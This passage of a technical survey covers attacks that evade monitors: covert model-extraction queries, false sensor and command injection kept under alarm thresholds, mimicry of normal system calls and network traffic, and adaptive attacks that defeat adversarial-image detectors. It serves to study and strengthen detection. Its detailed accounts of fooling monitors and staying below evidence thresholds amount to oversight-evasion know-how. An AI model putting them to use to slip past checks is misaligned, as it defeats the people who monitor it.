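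If benign clients send uniformly random inputs, a complete defence has to serve them. No efficient test can tell the covert learner's queries from theirs, so the defence has to serve the learner too. The learner can fix all its queries in advance without knowing anything about the defence. No efficiently computable statistic helps, however elaborate, including the history of queries near a tree's decision boundaries, which the detector in *Fraternal Twins* (2017) uses.

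If trees turned out to be easy to learn from random examples, an attacker would not need covert learning. The attacker could copy the tree with ordinary random queries, and the monitor would have nothing to detect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes whether trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random inputs as an open question, although efficient algorithms exist for certain other distributions. Canetti and Karchmer give an example that seems to resist all known techniques. Their function uses two separate groups of about log n inputs each, and adds the parity of the first group to the majority of the second. With 1,000 inputs, the function depends on only about 20 of them, but there are more than 10^23 ways to choose the ten in the first group.

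### How far the theorem reaches

The biggest restriction is on benign traffic. The queries for trees look like uniformly random bits, so they are hidden only on a service whose ordinary clients also send uniformly random bits. On a photo service they would look like static, and a simple stateless detector could reject them. Karchmer extends covert learning to some distributions in which each input bit has its own probability of being 1, but only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of inputs, roughly ten out of 1,000. The bits must still be independent, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph or successive words in a sentence.

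The theorem also assumes that the problem is too large for the owner's computers to solve. In the parity construction with 100 inputs, each bit of the mask has a 10% chance of being flipped, so about one masked query in 38,000 has no flips. A monitor could solve the equations for every query and recognise the unflipped ones as sums of suspiciously few random strings. The learner sends millions of masked queries at that size, so the monitor would find many unflipped ones. With 1,000 inputs, this approach fails because an unflipped mask occurs only once in about 90 trillion queries.

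A cap on queries could stop a learner that needs 100 million of them, but it would also limit heavy benign users. The owner can also change the answers, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that noise added independently of the input and the model is a weak defence, since an attacker can overcome it with only a logarithmic factor more queries. Canetti and Karchmer also consider an intermediary who deliberately falsifies answers. Their learner mixes in test queries whose correct answers it already knows. The intermediary cannot tell the tests from the real queries, so it cannot falsify only the answers to the real ones. The learner can therefore detect the deception and stop, but it is not guaranteed to obtain the model.

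A neural network can compute a small decision tree, so the theorem rules out an efficient observational defence that works for every network when benign inputs are uniformly random. But a network trained on photographs may be nothing like a small tree, in which case the covert learner's approximation might be useless. The theorem and the algorithm behind it therefore do not settle whether an attacker can covertly copy a typical image classifier or language model, or whether a monitor can prevent it.

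### When hardness protects the model

Hardness can also help the owner, and Karchmer's paper uses it to give a general argument for security. Suppose that typical models in some family are hard to learn from random examples, and that a defence ensures that every client's queries follow the benign distribution. An extractor then receives only random examples, so copying the model would mean solving the hard learning problem. The argument assumes average-case hardness because a family with only a few very hard models would not ensure that the one the owner deploys is hard to learn.

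The first condition is plausible for small trees with uniformly random inputs, but an efficient monitor cannot enforce the second against covert queries. The argument is more promising for model families with no covert learning algorithm. An owner could also enforce the second condition directly by choosing the inputs and showing clients only the answers to those inputs, but few clients would pay for a service that would not classify their own data.

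### Learning covertly without hardness assumptions

A learner can do without LPN if it has information that the observer lacks. Canetti and Karchmer give an example for models that depend on only about log n of their n inputs. The learner already knows the correct labels for a set of random strings that the observer has never seen. It flips one random bit in each string and queries only the altered version. If the answer differs from the known label, the flipped input affects the model's output. The altered string is uniformly random, so an observer who never sees the original cannot tell the query from a random one, even with unlimited computing power. In ordinary near-copy attacks, the monitor sees both the original and the altered version. An extractor using this method would need labelled examples from elsewhere, perhaps from an account that the monitor does not connect with the learner.

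*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. It reports little progress on new algorithms for the 2021 model, and suggests this may be because the model needs hardness assumptions and has a demanding definition. One alternative it describes splits the queries among several servers and protects the learner as long as the observer cannot watch all of them. The paper's own models distinguish target-covertness, which hides the thing being learned, from strategy-covertness, which hides what the learner is looking for. Strategy-covertness is closer to evading a monitor, because a service owner already knows its own model.

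Their simplest example of target-covertness uses the parity puzzle without noise. Suppose the secret has 1,000 bits and the learner publicly requests random examples until it has 990 independent equations. These leave 1,024 possible secrets, and an observer can only guess among them. The learner also has a private source that gives approximate averages instead of individual answers. With this source alone, the learner would need exponentially many queries to find the secret, but about 1,000 are enough to identify it among the remaining 1,024. The learner's advantage can be much greater with quantum data. For a certain class of quadratic functions of n bits, n private queries are enough for the learner, while the observer's chance of guessing the function is at most 2^−n.

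Anand and colleagues use an existing technique, classical shadows, for strategy-covertness. The learner requests random measurements of a quantum system and decides only afterwards which properties to calculate from the results. Someone watching the requests can therefore learn the broad class of properties that the measurements suit, but nothing more about the learner's choice. Estimating m properties that each involve at most k quantum bits takes on the order of log(m) · 4^k measurements.

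Secrecy is harder when the queries and answers are quantum states. Anand and colleagues prove that for some families of states, no method can hide the target from an unrestricted eavesdropper. They give one algorithm that hides it if the eavesdropper sees only the replies, and another that hides it if the eavesdropper has no quantum memory and treats every query the same way. The second eavesdropper can learn something only by measuring the learner's states, which disturbs them enough for the learner to notice. Anand and colleagues leave open what their new models imply for model extraction.

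## False sensor and control signals that stay under the alarm

Most of the attackers described so far want to learn something about a system. An attacker who has broken into the network of a factory, power grid or vehicle usually wants to change what the system physically does, for example to overfill a tank or steer a car out of its lane. To do this, the attacker falsifies the readings that reach the controller or the commands that leave it. The defender can use a model to predict the next water level in a tank to within a small error, which is an advantage over the owner of a chatbot, who can't predict a user's next question.

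### How a monitor checks a physical process

A controlled process has a state, such as the position and speed of a car, which the controller has to estimate from noisy sensors and from its own past commands. The standard model is linear:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),  y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the command, and y(k) is the set of readings. The random disturbances are w(k), and the sensor noise is v(k). The usual algorithm, a Kalman filter, predicts the next readings from the model and past readings. The monitor then subtracts the prediction from the actual readings. If the model is right and nobody interferes, the prediction errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a known spread.

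The simplest alarm is the chi-squared test, a stateless detector that squares each error and compares it with a threshold. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test keeps a running total of the errors, subtracts a small allowance at each step, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The operator of a power grid can check its many meters against one another. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines carrying 60 and 40. If someone changes the 60 to 70, the flows no longer add up and the operator can discard the bad reading. But if the attacker also changes the 100 to 110, the readings are consistent but false. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described such attacks in 2009 as false data injection. If the readings are y = Hx plus noise, where x is the state of the grid, and the attacker adds Hc for any c, the false readings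 fit the state x + c exactly as well as the true ones fitted x. The usual consistency check misses the change, however large it is. The attacker has to control every meter that the false change in state would affect, and a monitor that also predicts how the grid's state changes over time could still detect a sudden jump.

### Hiding a bias in the noise

An attacker who cannot make false signals perfectly consistent can still hide a small change in the noise. Suppose a process has one sensor, and the attacker shifts every prediction error by 0.2 standard deviations. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance about once in 370 steps without the attack and about once in 310 with it, a difference few operators would notice.

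A monitor that adds up the evidence across readings does much better. In normal noise, a shift of b standard deviations provides an average of b²/2 nats of evidence per reading, so this bias of 0.2 provides 0.02 nats. By Wald's formula, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate detects it after about 230 readings on average. A bias of 0.1 provides 0.005 nats per reading, as much as one flip of the 55% coin, and goes undetected for about 920 readings on average. If the sensor reports once a second, the attacker has about four minutes with the larger bias and 15 with the smaller one. That may be long enough to push a car off the road but too short to overfill a reservoir.

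### Strict stealth and ε-stealth

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to catch it than to raise a false alarm. This holds exactly when the KL divergence between the distributions of readings with and without the attack is zero.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, relax this to a limit on the evidence per step. They consider detectors that keep the share of missed attacks below a fixed level. The false-alarm rate of such a detector can fall exponentially as it collects more readings. An attack is ε-stealthy if this rate cannot fall faster than e^(−εk) after k steps. For statistically regular attacks, this means that the long-run KL divergence is at most ε nats per step. By this definition, the bias of 0.2 is 0.02-stealthy. But any fixed amount of evidence per step adds up without limit, so the monitor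 eventually catches the attack, and a smaller ε only delays detection.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, object to this and use the same term for a much stronger condition. In their definition, the best detector's detection rate may never exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε, however long the attack lasts. They prove that an attack qualifies if its total KL divergence never exceeds

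ln( 1 / (1 − ε²) ).

An attacker who reveals no more than 0.01 nats over the whole attack keeps the detector's advantage to at most 10 percentage points. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations reveals twice that in one step, and a constant bias lasting 1,000 steps must stay below 0.0045 standard deviations to remain within the limit. This limit is stricter than necessary for a constant bias in normal noise, where the best detector reaches a 10-point advantage only at about 0.032 nats. That would allow a bias of about 0.008 standard deviations over the same 1,000 steps.

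### False commands with honest sensors

Bai and colleagues study an attacker who replaces the commands but cannot touch the sensors. The attacker knows the model, the noise levels and the command that the controller meant to send. The damage is the increase in the average squared error of the controller's predictions, measured in units of the normal prediction variance. With one sensor, an ε-stealthy attacker can cause an increase of at most h, where

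h − ln(1 + h) = 2ε.

At 0.02 nats per step, the best attack adds h = 0.31 to the squared error. The constant bias of 0.2 produces the same amount of evidence but adds only 0.04. The best attack adds random noise, shaped so that the prediction errors remain independent and centred on zero but spread more widely. For small h, this extra spread produces only about h²/4 nats per step, while a bias that adds the same h to the squared error produces h/2.

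The attacker faces the same trade-off as under the square-root law. If the attacker cuts the evidence to a quarter, or 0.005 nats per step, the damage falls only by about half, to 0.15. But when an attacker hardly cares about detection, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the evidence.

The attacker can reach the bound if they can use the commands to shape the error of every sensor separately, which requires at least as many command channels as sensors. In a numerical example with two command channels and three sensors, Bai and colleagues constructed an attack that came close to the bound but did not reach it. When the bound is reachable, the attacker cannot do more damage by learning the true state or seeing the sensor readings.

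A strictly stealthy attacker does no damage in this setting. The attacker doesn't falsify the sensor readings, so the extra prediction error that counts as damage also shows up in the monitor's data. Franzmeyer's attacker could deceive a controller without leaving any evidence because they falsified its observations. The no-damage result also depends on an assumption that excludes plants where some sequence of commands moves the state without affecting the readings. In a process without noise, such sequences are the only undetectable attacks.

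*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to nonlinear processes that a monitor can observe continuously. Adding noise is then a bad choice for the attacker, because the monitor can become practically certain of the attack by sampling faster. In the paper's illustration, the attacker makes the disturbance 10% larger than usual for a fixed period. Each sample gives the monitor about 0.01 nats of evidence, so 100 samples in that period give about 1 nat and 300 give about 3. A steady push gives the monitor half the push's squared size multiplied by the time elapsed, and faster sampling adds nothing. The best stealthy attack in this model is therefore a push that varies with the state of the process. The difference between noise and a push would be smaller in practice, because the model assumes that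 disturbances are independent from one instant to the next, and gusts of wind are not.

Patil and colleagues tested an attacker on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated car. The attacker maximizes the damage minus a penalty λ for each nat of evidence, and chooses each push by simulating 10,000 possible futures. None of 100 runs entered the unsafe area without the attack, but some did under attack, and more did when λ was lower. They then gave the controller a strategy that assumes the worst such attacker is present, which is mathematically the same as a risk-averse strategy that gives extra weight to rare, severe outcomes. In the plotted runs, this controller kept the robot out of the unsafe area and the car on the road.

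The defender in these experiments knew in advance how much the attacker cared about staying hidden (λ). A real defender would have to guess λ, and preparing for a bolder attacker than the real one would make the controller needlessly cautious. Patil and colleagues also warn that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, such as during a fast attack on a vehicle.

### False sensor readings

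An attacker who controls the sensors can do far more. Khazraei and colleagues study controllers that use ordinary sensors and a neural network that interprets camera images. Their attacker falsifies both kinds of input to make the process appear slightly away from its true position. The controller corrects this false displacement and so pushes the real process away from its target. The attacker increases the displacement exactly as a real deviation would grow without control, so the falsified inputs always appear to obey the laws of physics.

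This leaves little evidence. Suppose, for example, that a deviation grows by 10% per step if uncorrected, that the controller's corrections instead halve it at every step, and that random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01. The sensor is exact, and the attacker begins with a displacement of 0.001. The apparent state jumps by a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives the monitor 0.005 nats of evidence. After that, the apparent state moves exactly as it would in normal operation, so the monitor receives no further evidence. Meanwhile, the displacement keeps growing by 10% per step, and after 73 steps it exceeds 1, a hundred times the standard deviation of the disturbances.

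An initial displacement ten times smaller would cut the total evidence to a hundredth and delay the damage by only about 24 steps. Because the process is unstable, it amplifies a tiny initial change without any further deviation in the readings, so the square-root law does not protect the defender here.

Khazraei and colleagues prove conditions under which similar attacks work on nonlinear processes:

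- Without control, the process must be unstable enough for a small displacement to grow as large as the attacker wants.
- With control, it must return to its target quickly enough for the difference between the apparent process and a normal one to fade.

The second condition means that a better controller can make the attack harder to detect. A less accurate image network weakens the attacker's guarantee of stealth, but it also makes the controller perform worse when there is no attack.

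To attack a linear process without raising the alarm, an attacker only needs to know its equations of motion. For a nonlinear process, the attacker must either have a good estimate of the current state or accept a trade-off between damage and stealth. The conditions for a stealthy attack are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that fails them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect a process that is stable without control to resist these attacks, but they leave the proof to later work.

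In a simulation, the attack targeted a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attacker began with a false heading of 0.001 radians, which at that speed moves the car sideways by about 2.5 centimetres every second. Over 1,000 runs, a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test, both set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised alarms as often after the attack began as before. That rate would be far too high for a real car, but lowering it would make the tests less sensitive, which would not have helped the defender. A second camera beyond the attacker's reach might have helped, because the attack relies on falsifying all the data the monitor receives, and the second camera's readings would soon contradict the first's.

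In a power grid, several attackers may each control only one meter. They cannot easily coordinate the changes that false data injection requires, since each would have to know what the others were adding. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which each attacker instead adds independent random noise to one meter. The attackers choose the amount of noise to reduce what the readings reveal about the state of the grid, with a penalty for KL divergence between the distributions of readings with and without the attack.

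Ye and colleagues prove that these choices have exactly one Nash equilibrium, where no attacker can gain by changing only their own noise. In simulations on a standard test grid with nine junctions, the attackers took turns adjusting their noise. The first to act added a lot because the grid was still clean, so the combined noise was too conspicuous by the end of the first round. The attackers then cut back until they reached the equilibrium.

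The attackers must see one another's choices to adjust in this way, so they are less independent than "decentralized" suggests. Because there is only one equilibrium, each attacker could instead compute it alone, but would then need a model of the whole grid. Independent noise is also easier to detect than coordinated false readings, because neighbouring meters normally agree and the noise makes them disagree.

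### What changes on real equipment

These results come from proofs and simulations, in which the defender's model of normal behaviour is usually correct. In real plants, valves wear out and sensors drift, which causes prediction errors even without an attack. Suppose a monitor uses Wald's test to look for a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, and a worn valve causes a harmless bias of 0.1. Each reading then leaves the evidence total unchanged on average, instead of lowering it by 0.02 nats as in a healthy plant. The total fluctuates at random and eventually crosses any threshold, so the intended 1% false-alarm rate approaches 100% the longer the monitor runs. The owner can raise the threshold or allow for the bias, but both let an attacker send larger false signals without triggering the alarm.

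Model errors are also a problem for the attacker. The nearly traceless attack on an unstable process requires the displacement to follow the real dynamics, and every error in the attacker's model adds evidence at each step. Khazraei's attacker escaped detection using a linear approximation of the simulated car, but that car was a simple model with four variables. Simulations like these cannot establish whether model errors would hurt the attacker or the defender more in a working plant. They also measure damage as prediction error or distance from a target, and judging whether a given error would burst a pipe or only waste energy requires knowledge of the particular plant.

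In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), David Urbina and colleagues used simulations, data from real systems, and tests on industrial testbeds, including a small water-treatment plant. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector and stays just below its threshold, and measured how far the attacker can push the process in a given time. They compared this with the average time between false alarms, so that a detector could not look good by raising alarms constantly. Many detection schemes proposed by other researchers did little to limit this attacker. Detectors that kept a running total limited the damage better than those that judged each reading alone.

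If an alarm goes off at three standard deviations, an attacker who controls the sensor readings can keep the error at 2.9 standard deviations indefinitely. With a CUSUM test, which accumulates errors over time, and an allowance of half a standard deviation, any average error above 0.5 eventually triggers the alarm. The attacker can still do harm at 0.5, but more slowly. Urbina and colleagues found that well-chosen detectors can reduce the impact of stealthy attacks in several cases, but did not show that they can prevent it. A testbed also lacks many of the irregularities of a large plant, such as shift changes, repairs and equipment of different ages, which determine how sensitive a detector can be before operators start ignoring its alarms.

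### A secret random signal

These monitors are all passive, but a defender can also act on the process and check that the readings respond. This helps detect a replay attack, in which the attacker records the sensors during normal operation and plays the recording back while damaging the plant. Because the recorded readings are genuine, they have the same statistics as normal behaviour. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, reportedly hid its activity this way.

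Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure in 2009 that later became known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and keeps the signal secret. Honest readings show the plant's response to it, while a recording shows only the response to some earlier signal. (Patil and colleagues also call their cautious controller a watermarking policy, but it involves no secret signal.)

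The defender can use the same calculation as for the hidden bias to estimate how quickly a secret signal exposes false readings. Suppose the signal typically moves the next reading by 0.2 standard deviations of the normal prediction error. If we ignore its later effects, each false reading without this response gives about 0.02 nats of evidence on average, and the monitor catches the attack after about 230 steps. Doubling the signal reduces this to about 58 steps.

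The controller constantly disturbs its own plant by adding this signal. A signal with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations adds variance equal to 4% of the normal prediction variance, and doubling the effect raises this to 16%. Faster detection therefore means less precise control or higher energy use, even if no attacker ever appears.

Watermarking only detects readings that lack the plant's response to the secret signal, so it doesn't make Khazraei's or Bai's attack easier to detect. Khazraei's attacker shifts the true readings, so the false readings still contain that response. Bai's attacker adds noise to the controller's commands but leaves the secret signal in place, and the uncompromised sensors report the response as usual.

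## Tests on single altered inputs

A mail server or an image service has no physical model to predict its next input, so a stateless detector there measures features of each input, such as the bytes in a packet, and compares them with the usual values for benign inputs. These detectors often do well against known attacks, but much worse when the attacker knows which features they measure.

### Mimicry of normal program behaviour

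Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied monitors that watch a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. The monitor they tested, pH, first records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. It then counts the runs of six in later activity that are missing from that record. An intruder who takes over the program usually makes it issue calls in an unfamiliar order, which produces many mismatches.

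Wagner and Soto describe evasion in terms of two sets. A contains the call sequences that the monitor accepts, and M contains the sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. The intruder can avoid detection exactly when the two sets overlap. M includes sequences padded with calls that have no effect, such as a request to open a file that does not exist, so it is larger than it seems. The monitor ignored the details of each call and whether it succeeded, and Wagner and Soto found that they could make almost every type of call have no effect in this way. Their program searched for an overlap in less than a second.

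Wagner and Soto trained the monitor pH for two days on a program that serves files over a network, then chose a published attack more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. Their first search for a disguised version found nothing, because the attack needed three types of system call that always caused a mismatch. They rewrote the attack to do similar harm without those calls, and the search found a sequence with no mismatches. Eight of its roughly 135 calls did the intruder's work, and the rest were padding. They used a separate program to confirm that the sequence would match pH's record, but did not build a working attack from it.

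The monitor could block one way of doing the harm while leaving others open. A defender can run the same search before deploying a monitor, but the search covers only the goals and rewritings the defender has thought of.

### Blending into normal network traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to network packets. It targeted PAYL, a monitor that learns how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length. PAYL scores a new packet by adding up its deviations from these frequencies, giving more weight to bytes whose frequency normally varies little. Attack packets stand out because they contain machine code, while normal web requests are mostly printable text.

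The attacker first observes some normal packets to estimate the monitor's profile. The attacker then replaces the bytes of the code with bytes that are common in normal traffic, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences in frequency. A short routine in the packet reverses the substitution when it arrives. The byte that the disguised code overuses most determines how much padding a perfect match needs:

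final length = δ · (length of disguised code),  δ = max over bytes of (frequency in the code / normal frequency).

For example, if a byte makes up 10% of the disguised code but only 4% of normal traffic, the final packet must be at least 2.5 times as long as the code.

Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department, about 4.4 million packets. The attacker's estimate of the profile settled after 8 to 40 packets. PAYL could detect every attack generated by the baseline, an existing tool that added padding but did not substitute bytes. The blended attack, split across five packets of 730 bytes each, escaped detection even when the threshold was low enough to flag 10% of normal traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack needed only two packets to escape.

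A second version of PAYL counted pairs of neighbouring bytes. Finding a one-for-one substitution that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, an attack can contain some abnormal pairs as long as its score stays below the alarm threshold. The pair-counting version needed a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and a substitution found by a quick approximate method stayed below it. Five packets again escaped detection at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

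### Feature matching as an optimization problem

In both experiments, the attacker looks for an input that still works and whose features are close enough to benign values. If s is the detector's score, τ its threshold and W the set of inputs that still achieve the attacker's goal, the attacker solves

minimize cost(x′) subject to x′ ∈ W and s(x′) ≤ τ.

The size of an alteration might be measured by the amount of padding or the visible change to a picture. The owner has to set the threshold τ high enough to let unusual but benign inputs through, which also gives the attacker room to deviate.

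This kind of attack is easiest with images, because nearly any combination of pixel values is a valid picture and a small change to a pixel usually causes a small change in a neural network's output. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how every pixel affects the classifier and the detector, then adjust all the pixels together in many small steps. The main constraint is that the picture should still look the same.

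Programs, packets and web pages are harder to alter without breaking them. A single wrong instruction can crash a program, and a web page that imitates a bank's login form must still display properly and send the password to the attacker. The attacker can calculate the ideal feature values and then find that no working input has them. In the attack that Fogla and colleagues used, 99 bytes had to stay at the start of the request and the decoding routine had to remain readable, so the attacker could only compensate by adjusting the other bytes. Packets of 418 bytes left less room for this, so the attack on single-byte PAYL at a 10% false-alarm rate needed 17 packets instead of five.

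But programs and packets also have parts whose content hardly matters, such as calls that do nothing, padding and parts of a web page that the browser never displays. An attacker can use these to change the features a lot without affecting the attack. Detectors are therefore harder to evade if they measure something the attack depends on, such as which file a program opens. Fogla and colleagues recommend monitors that consider the syntax and meaning of traffic, though these run more slowly. The researchers also suggest counting pairs of bytes a secret distance apart, so that the attacker does not know which frequencies to match, but they had only preliminary results.

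### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Most of the experiments used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first attacked only the classifier, as if the attacker did not know about the detector. They then tried adaptive attacks, which they designed with full knowledge of each detector. A typical one minimized

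‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) ).

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x. The second, ℓ, is small when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and ℓ_D is small when the detector accepts the picture. The constant c sets the balance between similarity and deception.

Three of the detectors used a second neural network, or an extra "adversarial" class, trained on examples of attacks. One of them examined the classifier's internal layers and caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of attacks that were stronger but still not designed to evade the detector, with false alarms on 28% of benign pictures. The adaptive attack defeated it completely with changes 34% larger but still invisible. Small changes to a picture can fool a network trained to spot altered pictures, just as they can fool the classifier it protects.

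Three other methods used principal component analysis, which describes pictures by the directions in which they vary most. One relied on the finding that altered digits differ from normal ones in directions where normal digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the MNIST images, which are almost always black in the originals but not in the altered versions. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid changing the picture in those directions. Another method discarded such directions before classifying the picture, but an ordinary image network with no defence was harder to fool than this classifier.

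Two detectors compared distributions. One was the batch test by Grosse and colleagues, which had needed only about 50 inputs to detect earlier attacks. Against the stronger attack, it found no significant difference in a batch of 100 digits or in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The other detector measured how close a picture's internal representation was to those of training pictures with the same label. By this measure, altered CIFAR-10 pictures were more typical than the originals 80% of the time. The detector did better on MNIST, where the adaptive attack had to make its changes nearly twice as large, and people could begin to notice them.

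The last two methods altered the input or the network and checked how this affected the label. Blurring the picture removed 80% of the weakest adversarial examples, but it failed once the attacker treated the blur as another layer of the classifier. The other method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the predictions agree. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed the objective so that the picture had to fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 this required changes about five times as large, though still too small to see. They considered dropout the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken.

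Transfer attacks also work against detectors. Carlini and Wagner trained two versions of one detector, the attacker's and the defender's, each on half of the training data. Of the examples they built to fool the attacker's version, 98% also fooled the defender's. The changes to the inputs were only 4% larger than those needed for a transfer attack on an unprotected network. Keeping a detector's parameters secret may therefore offer little protection if the attacker knows the method and can obtain similar data.

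### What tests with unaware attackers can show

A test in which the attacker ignores the detector is most informative when the detector fails, because a detector that misses these attacks will not do better against attackers who try to evade it. When the detector succeeds, the test shows only that it recognizes the attacks tested and perhaps similar ones. That can still be useful against people who run published tools and never learn that a detector exists.

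There may also be no attacker who adapts to the detector. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) uses adversarial alterations of physics data to find weaknesses in the models that analyse them. The alterations fooled the unprotected models in about 70% of decisions on average, and a detector trained on such alterations reduced this to between 5% and 8%. Physicists who are worried about flaws in their simulations, rather than sabotage, may not need a stricter test than this.

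Testing a detector on unfamiliar attacks does not show how well it catches attacks designed to evade it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, sets a false-alarm target of 2% and tests its detector on the same dataset, a different dataset, and a different attack method. These comparisons measure how well the detector generalizes, but a new attack method may be as easy to detect as the old one if neither tries to evade the detector.

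The results of adaptive tests depend on the skill of the person who designs the attack. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt on dropout, they would have reported a detection rate of 60%. A failed adaptive attack is evidence for a detector, but it does not rule out a better attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend using strong attacks, testing on more than one dataset, and reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

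### Tramèr's reduction

It may seem easier to notice that someone has altered a picture than to work out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two problems are closely related. He considers a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around a picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn this into a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance ε/2:

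1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture by at most ε/2. The search will always find a picture the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered version. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered version, and therefore within ε of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

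The second step is impractical, so the construction does not give a usable classifier. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and even if each could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2^3,072 pictures to check. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Nobody had found a way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation, so a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as a claim of very robust classification.

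Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against changes of total size up to 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% against changes up to 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack, and other researchers had already broken several of them.

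The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally inefficient detector robust at ε, though this detector rejects some unaltered pictures. The best results for defences with mathematically proven robustness fit this relationship closely. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 of the full range in each colour value, and one detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

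This does not prove that detection is impossible. An efficient detector could exist even where an equally robust and efficient classifier does not. The argument also concerns the worst possible alteration within a given distance, which an attacker with limited knowledge or few queries may never find. It requires a consistent measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks that place a conspicuous patch on part of a picture.

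### Recent detectors

More recent work often includes adaptive tests. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one neural network to another, uses attacks on both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation. But many main results still come from tests with attackers who are unaware of the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how strongly a picture matches a fixed set of text descriptions. In its main setting, the attacker knows everything about the underlying model but tries to change only its classification. The paper examines attacks on the detector separately.

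*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a detector to withstand adaptive attacks. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained on altered pictures designed to fool both networks. The system rejects a picture if the verifier's score for the classifier's label is too low. In the tests, the attacker knew this rule and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the system caught about 39% of successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 22% at 1%. It did substantially better than older detectors under direct attack, mainly because of the adaptive training.

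The detector did much worse against a second attack, which limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each colour value. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught about 3% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, fewer than the 5% that flagging pictures at random would catch. This may be partly because the second attack was allowed a total change of 3.0, while changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a total of only about 1.7. The detector caught 62% of the attacks on STL-10, whose pictures have nine times as many pixels at their original size. The corresponding total there is about 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 was stricter.

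Tramèr's check supports the 39% figure. He calculates a detector's minimum robust accuracy by subtracting its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which here gives 100 − 5 − 61 − 7, or about 27%. By the reduction, this implies a classifier that is 27% accurate against changes of 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had already reached about 79%, so the claim is believable. The claimed performance is also well below what an inefficient detector built from that classifier could achieve.

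Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives 10 million benign pictures a day would wrongly reject 100,000 of them, and more than three quarters of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 would get through. An attacker who cannot see the verifier's parameters would probably do worse than the one in these tests, but Carlini and Wagner's experiment with a copied detector suggests the difference could be small.

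## Tests on query histories, and attackers who adapt to them

A finished adversarial example is hard to recognise, but a stateful detector can look for the near-identical queries an attacker sends while searching for one.

### Counting nearby queries

Chen and colleagues built the first stateful detector for such searches. It keeps a separate history for each account and handles every new picture in four steps:

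1. A neural network called the encoder turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector measures how far this list is from the list of each earlier query on the account.
3. It averages the 50 smallest distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The owner then closes the account, either at once or after a random delay.

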